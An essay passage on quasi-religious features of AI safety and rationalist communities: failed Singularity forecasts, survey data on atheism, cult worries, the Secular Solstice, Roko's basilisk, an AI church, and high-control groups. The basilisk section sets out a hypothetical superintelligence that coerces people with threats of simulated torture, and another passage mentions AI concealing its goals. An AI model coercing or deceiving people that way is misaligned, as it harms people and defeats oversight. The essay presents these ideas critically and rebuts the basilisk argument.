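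Cole-Turner observes that when a dated prophecy fails, people usually keep the broad belief and revise the details. The first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and their successors revised that expectation. Singularitarians also have failed predictions to explain, such as Yudkowsky's date of 2008. Vinge wrote in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023, but his outer limit was 2030, so it is too early to call his whole forecast wrong.

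Keeping the broad belief after a failed prediction can be reasonable, depending on how much confidence a person gives up. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build a superintelligence in the next 40 years, with each year equally likely. If 20 years pass without one, 25% remains for the next 20 years, alongside the 50% she gave to its not happening within the 40 years. Her new estimate should therefore be 25/75, or about 33%. If she had started at 90%, it should fall only to 45/55, or about 82%.

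If she still says 50% after 20 years, she needs some other reason, such as faster progress than she expected. Without one, she is behaving as Camping did that summer. But dropping to zero after one missed date would also be a mistake.

Sceptics should have to pass the same test. Geraci reports that nearly all the contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought a computer would need at least centuries to equal the human brain. That estimate already looks much too cautious, and sceptics who have not become less confident since then should also explain why.

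Another warning sign is a belief that is immune to argument. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky told the list that any argument against the Singularity came from "your merely human mind". He also said that he had "looked into the Beyond", meaning he knew from experience what it was like to deal with greater and lesser intelligence. This closely resembles a claim to private revelation, since nobody else could check it, though he added that he might be wrong.

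Sandberg, whom the writer Damien Broderick quotes in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, complained that people ended discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond the Singularity, as believers do by saying that something is the will of God. Bostrom objected in the same collection that if we could know nothing about what came afterwards, we would have no reason to try to steer it. He thought that a superintelligence would probably keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. People can dispute this prediction because it rests on a claim about how minds work.

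It is also a bad sign when people believe something because the alternative is unbearable. In the essay where he warned about transcendental dreams, Brin wrote that he believed a singularity was highly likely because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He also gave some evidence that people were becoming wiser, but the awfulness of nuclear or germ warfare is not part of that evidence. A few enthusiasts went further and treated belief as something that could help cause the Singularity. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send messages about the Singularity on the first of every month, at 20:45 if possible, on the theory that greater awareness would bring it sooner.

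By these standards, Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 counts against the charge, because he gave up the most comforting part of his belief. His present view is harder to test because he expects the disaster to come from machines so capable that they need not show their goals until it is too late. Years of apparent safety would therefore not by themselves refute him.

The same is true of some warnings that turned out to be correct. Engineers can say for years that a dam will fail in a great flood, and an ordinary winter won't show whether they are right. But they can say in advance what cracks they expect to find, and agree to worry less if inspectors don't find them. People who expect AI to kill everyone can similarly state which behaviours in weaker systems would make them more or less afraid. Anyone who refuses to name a result that would make them less afraid is closer to religious faith,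 even if they don't believe in God.

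## Authority, worship and ritual in AI safety communities

Yudkowsky worried early on that people who expected a superintelligence might form a cult. In the Principles of 2000, he told Singularitarians that they owed nobody obedience. He returned to the problem in the Sequences, a long series of blog essays about clear thinking that he finished in 2009. LessWrong formed around those essays. Its regulars call themselves rationalists, and many of the first AI safety researchers came from this group.

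### Religion as the standard mistake

Yudkowsky often used religion in the Sequences as his example of bad reasoning. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* he compares it to the dead canary that warns miners of gas. If religion vanished tomorrow, he writes, people would still make the mistakes that had allowed it to spread. He imagines teaching students general methods of thinking without ever mentioning religion, then checking five years later whether they had lost their faith at a higher rate than a control group. He thought one undergraduate course could cover nearly everything the students needed, and that some Nobel laureates had never taken such a course.

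One of Yudkowsky's laureates was the economist Robert Aumann, an Orthodox Jew. Aumann was an awkward choice because he proved a theorem, often cited by LessWrong members, about when rational people can go on disagreeing. He almost certainly knows the undergraduate material. Either he doesn't apply it to his religion, or he does and reaches a different answer from Yudkowsky's. In both cases, the class might not have had the effect Yudkowsky hoped for.

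Few people on LessWrong are religious. The latest results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page are from the 2024 survey and were published in March 2025. The 279 respondents had religious views much like those of the larger group surveyed the previous year.

| Religious view | 2023 (547 answers) | 2024 (275 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist and not spiritual | 67.1% | 64.4% |
| Atheist but spiritual | 10.4% | 13.5% |
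| Agnostic | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Lukewarm theist | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Committed theist | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Deist, pantheist or similar | 2.7% | 2.2% |

In 2024, 78% of respondents were atheists and 9% were theists. About 63% had grown up in theist families, so most of those raised by believers had stopped believing. Yudkowsky wanted this result from his class, but the survey had no question about whether respondents lost their faith before or after they found the site. People also chose whether to take part, and far fewer did than in 2016, when there were 3,083 responses.

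A larger survey, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, supports the same conclusion. It covers 5,975 readers of a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, which shares much of its audience with LessWrong. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong surveys, compares these readers with American adults and reports that 77% of the readers were nonreligious, against 27% of the adults. The organiser warns that the analysis is rough. The two surveys also asked different questions, which matters because someone can belong to no religion and still believe in God, but that would not account for the whole fifty-point gap.

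A community that treats religion as its standard example of a mistake may learn to notice that mistake only in other people. Yudkowsky saw this danger himself, and wrote that teaching clever people a long list of biases can make them stupid if they aren't also warned to look for those biases in arguments they agree with.

### The fear of becoming a cult

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward cultishness unless its members constantly resist. Even when the goal is good, its followers are human, so they favour insiders, praise the cause more and more, and start to see critics as enemies. He compared resisting this to air conditioning, which keeps a house cool in summer only while it is running. He said that calling the group "rational" helps no more than putting a "Cold!" sign on the house, and gave Ayn Rand's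 followers as an example of people who rallied around reason and still became half a cult.

He thought every group was cultish to some degree, so he wanted people to ask how cultish a group was and in what respects. Scientists, for instance, can check whether journals favour famous authors and hide authors' names from reviewers. One commenter suggested that a group devoted to reason is at least open to criticism it can't dismiss. Another answered that such a group can dismiss the criticism by redefining "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods.

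Later that month, in *Cultish Countercultishness*, he complained about people who nervously asked him, "This isn't a cult, is it?" He thought they wanted reassurance. They would find a list of the signs of a cult, notice that their own group didn't deprive anyone of sleep, and stop watching for the other signs. He also thought many of them were only afraid of looking odd to their friends, and that cults use the same fear to keep members from leaving.

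Yudkowsky admitted that his two favourite causes, singularitarianism and rationality, were both at risk. Singularitarians might turn a powerful AI into what he called a "Super Happy Agent", defined mainly by agreeing with every nice thing said about it. This is a fair description of the "Powers" he had believed in as a teenager.

He also thought his readers had overcorrected. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* compares two appeals for money. At the synagogue he had to attend as a boy, members called out their pledges from their seats, and anyone with an objection raised it at another time. When he ran an appeal for his institute, people on the mailing lists immediately posted their reasons for not giving. Others were donating, one of them $111.11, but none of them said so in public, so each donor saw only objections and might have thought nobody else had given.

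He concluded that people who tolerate only disagreement are being irrational too. He imagined training rationalists to wear a uniform and applaud a speaker, to get them used to agreeing as well as objecting, and conceded that this sounded like "an evil cult".

Yudkowsky was right that the donors' silence gave everyone a false picture. But a charity that hears too many objections only raises less money, whereas a group that expects the end of the world may do something terrible if it hears too few. The synagogue he describes avoids this problem fairly well because objectors get a turn to speak.

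Eliezer Yudkowsky does not seem to have wanted disciples. In 2022 he wrote a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and complained in it that after twenty-one years he was still the only person who could write it, although he had tried hard to replace himself. A reader answered that this looked cult-like from outside. Gurus rarely complain of having no successor, but depending on one man's judgement is a risk whether or not he encourages it.

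### The Secular Solstice

Some rationalists missed parts of religion and decided they could have them without God. In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a musician, invited 20 friends to a living room in New York to sing about the first winter campfires and the newest technology. According to the Secular Solstice website, 50 people came the next year and 150 the year after. Groups in other American cities, Britain, Germany and Australia have since held their own solstice events. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 97 of 545 people said they had been to one.

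A Secular Solstice evening usually lasts about two hours, three-quarters of it music. It starts with cheerful songs. The organisers then put out the lights one by one as the songs and readings become more sombre, until a single candle is left. Someone tells a personal story about a hardship and about finding good reasons to keep trying. At the first Solstice, the organisers put out the last candle too, and everyone sat together in the dark. Afterwards the lights come back on and people sing about the future they hope to build. According to the guide on the Secular Solstice site, organisers should face difficult truths "without resorting to comforting lies".

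"Beyond the Reach of God", Yudkowsky's essay about a universe in which nothing prevents the worst from happening, suits the dark part of a Secular Solstice evening. A reader at the 2014 service in Oakland told the audience, "We live in a world beyond the reach of God" (Religion News Service, 2014). A speaker quoted in World Religion News' *Secular Solstice* concluded more cheerfully that without God there is also no limit on the good that people can do. That doesn't follow, since physics and human ability still limit how much good people can do.

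A visitor could easily mistake the Solstice for a church service, though the organisers left out any claim about the supernatural. Religion News Service's *Hacking the good from religion at a secular solstice* (2018) describes a bearded man in a black robe giving speeches in a Manhattan theatre, while the audience rose to call out "I am here".

Rationalists argued about whether adopting ritual was wise. Supporters said that people evolved with ritual and can't just ignore it, so they may as well use it to strengthen true beliefs and good habits. One opponent thought that using ritual to push ideas deep into people's minds was wrong whatever the ideas were. Others didn't mind a party with songs, but disliked hearing that every LessWrong group ought to want one. Arnold took the objections seriously and admitted that ritual could drive away newcomers and some valued members. LessWrong's page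 on ritual advises care because many rituals affect how people think.

The opponents have a point, because a song makes a false belief as memorable as a true one. The music coordinator at one Solstice told the audience that "when we sing together, we forget ourselves", which describes both the attraction and the danger. But people go once a year, know roughly what will happen, and go home afterwards, which limits the danger.

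The order of the evening poses a less obvious problem. It follows the sun, which returns after the solstice regardless of what anyone hopes. A person who believes that AI will probably kill everyone has no similar recovery to expect. The guide asks the storyteller for good reasons to hope, but an organiser who couldn't find any would have to change the ending or pretend. Following the programme every December could revive a feeling of providence in people who have stopped believing in it.

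Arnold, who founded the Solstice, has limited authority over it. He later wrote that the big New York event was only an advertisement for the real Solstice, a small holiday at home with family and close friends. Another participant replied that he would pay attention to Arnold's view because Arnold had started it, but that he disagreed pretty strongly.

### Roko's basilisk

Nobody planned the community's most notorious religious idea as a ritual or a creed. In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people for not helping to create it. Readers later named it after the basilisk, a mythical serpent that kills anyone who looks at it. The argument goes roughly like this:

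- A benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as early as possible, because people whom it could have saved die every day until it does.
- It cannot reach back in time. But people alive now can think about what it will do, and some would help to build it if they expected it to punish them otherwise.
- So it has a reason to be the kind of machine that punishes those who knew about it and did not help. If they had already died, it could torture simulated copies of them.
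- The threat cannot influence anyone who never heard of it, so punishing those people would be pointless. Whoever reads the argument loses this protection.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein quotes him as saying that the affair had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Many outsiders assumed he believed the argument, but he wrote in 2014 that he had not thought it was correct and had objected to spreading an idea that might hurt people.

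Most members rejected the argument. The usual objection is that once the machine exists, it has nothing to gain from torturing anybody. By then people have already helped or failed to help, and punishing them would use up resources without making the machine exist any sooner.

Whether a future machine carries out its threats makes no difference to what people in 2010 imagined it would do. A defender can reply that the machine might carry them out so that people in the past would take them seriously. Yudkowsky had worked on theories in which a mind should choose as if it were setting a policy that others can predict, and keeping threats may benefit someone whose intentions others can read perfectly. But people in 2010 could only imagine the machine's intentions, because they couldn't inspect a program that didn't exist.

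The threat also fails if people refuse to give in to such threats, because a machine that foresaw this would have no reason to make them. Someone could just as easily imagine a machine that tortures everyone who *did* help. Pascal's Wager has the same problem, since someone who bets on one god may offend another.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler reads the Roko's Basilisk episode as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that work like a religion among people who would not call them one. She points out that the argument draws on older religious arguments, that it caused anxiety, and that people tend to imagine a future AI as a being with intentions toward humans. She finds this especially interesting in a community that wanted to perfect human reason and ridiculed religion.

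The likeness is real because, unlike in most singularitarian predictions, some people here suffer for failing to serve the machine. Singler's reading fits the frightened readers best. It fits the majority less well, because they thought about a god-like being and rejected it. If that counted as religion, most atheist philosophers would be implicitly religious.

Epstein calls the basilisk a larger and more influential attempt to organise a community of believers than any AI church, and compares it to hell "right down to the need to convert every nonbeliever". But the basilisk never had an organisation, and a kind person who believed the argument would tell nobody, because telling people puts them in danger. Yudkowsky banned the idea for this reason, but the ban backfired and made it famous.

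The ban is also the episode's best evidence about authority. One man decided what several thousand adults could safely discuss on a site he had founded to teach them to think for themselves. A moderator may reasonably remove something that is making readers ill, but the ban also made it harder to discuss the argument's weaknesses. Hearing about those weaknesses would probably have helped frightened readers more than silence did.

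### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had made a fortune from self-driving cars at Google, did want to worship an AI. His church, Way of the Future, came out of that industry rather than LessWrong. Epstein reports that Levandowski told the American tax authorities it would promote "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In a 2017 interview with *Wired*, he said he didn't mean a god who causes lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

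He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced he was restarting it and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. He now spoke of things that could see and know everything, and would "maybe help us and guide us".

People who work on AI safety would call it a machine and ask what its builders trained it to do, how anyone had checked, and whether anyone could turn it off. Knowing that the machine is much cleverer than we are doesn't answer any of these questions, and Levandowski's "maybe" suggests that he knew this. Worship could also make the problem worse, because a congregation that takes a machine for a god is unlikely to report its faults and even less likely to turn it off.

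Yudkowsky's Super Happy Agent is close to what Levandowski described. Critics sometimes group the two men together because both think a machine could become vastly more intelligent than people, but they disagree about nearly everything people should do in response.

### High-control groups

The worst failures happened in small groups at the edge of the rationalist community. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article published in *Asterisk* in August 2025, counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people who had been involved with such groups. Three of the groups did serious damage:

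- **Black Lotus** was a camp at the Burning Man festival, with a system of metaphysics based on a role-playing game. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught that everybody acts from hidden selfish motives. Former members have accused him of abuse.
- **Leverage Research** tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together, dated one another, and questioned each other about their beliefs in sessions that lasted for hours.
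- **The Zizians** are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan connects with six violent deaths.

Researchers at Leverage thought that bad mental habits could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and began calling these habits "demons". The term was at first a metaphor, but over time many of them came to think that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. They eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Although they came from a community that mocked religion, they had reinvented the idea of demonic possession without taking it from scripture.

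Brennan blames several things. The Sequences seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will solve their problems and put them among the few who shape humanity's future, which attracts people who want an authority to remake them. Some find it hard to leave because they arrive ill, poor or cut off from their families. Rationalists also admire people who act on the full consequences of their beliefs, which is dangerous when the beliefs are wrong. If someone thinks AI is about to end the world but can't get a job preventing it, almost any project that claims to help can look worth joining.

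The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that some rationalists reject ordinary experts without being able to do better themselves. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. People who had learned to distrust churches and universities could still defer to a man who ran a camp in the desert. Yudkowsky's warnings about cults were meant to correct much the same weakness.

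Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused the harm and were not just excuses for a leader's control. Brennan thinks the Zizians became violent because their version of decision theory required them always to escalate when threatened. The best evidence is that a man accused of murdering a witness against several of them seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. But the group has no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that any account of its inner life is speculative.

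The Zizians' rule resembles the standard answer to the basilisk, that people should not give in to threats. But that answer does not require violence, since someone can refuse to pay a blackmailer without attacking him.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had given a more social explanation two years earlier in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*. He describes a group whose members are insecure or competing for something scarce, and who show their devotion by giving up more and more. People who find this too demanding leave, so the average member becomes more devoted, and the remaining members profess more extreme beliefs to keep up.

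Leverage gives some support to Habryka, because its research groups shared a theory but turned out differently. Those with practical projects, such as developing a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, unlike those whose members spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's minds. So the theory alone was not enough to make a group go wrong, though it did shape what people did to one another in those sessions. Brennan found the same pattern at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which also recruited idealistic young people who thought the future depended on them. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program, and now has an ordinary job and gives to charity.

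Based on this pattern, Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the group, separate their work from their housing and therapy, and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning that end in hurting someone. Brennan also suggests that rationalists talk more about acts that nobody should commit even with a really good argument, such as murder, which religions have usually forbidden through commandments.

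Brennan chose the groups because they had gone wrong, so it is hard to say how far any of this generalises. Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional", and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". An online critic replied that LessWrong produces far more cults than a town of the same size would. Neither the interviewee nor the critic had figures, and a town is a poor comparison because most of its residents, unlike LessWrong's members, did not join to change how they think. A fairer comparison would be with other movements that attract unattached young people to the San Francisco Bay Area, several of which have also become absorbed in their members' psychology.

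The groups' failures are also weak evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because a belief that everyone may die could make people desperate and self-important just as easily if it were true as if it were false.

### AI safety beyond LessWrong

AI safety is now much larger than this one community. It includes researchers inside AI companies, academics, civil servants and campaigners, many of whom came to it from computer science or public policy. Even some of its opponents have noticed how little unites its members. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. They complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community".

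The Sequences come closest, but even on LessWrong only 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey had read all or nearly all of them, and 3% had never heard of them. LessWrong and AI safety also overlap only partly. In 2024, only 15% of respondents gave AI as their main field of work or study, and that includes people who build AI as well as people who try to make it safe. So we cannot infer what AI safety researchers believe about God from the figures on LessWrong's atheism, or how most of them live from the Solstice or the Zizians.

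People who work at AI companies also answer to a different kind of authority. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on the company's next model has financial reasons to agree with her employer, even without a charismatic leader. Yudkowsky's question about how much cultishness there is, and where, also applies to these companies.
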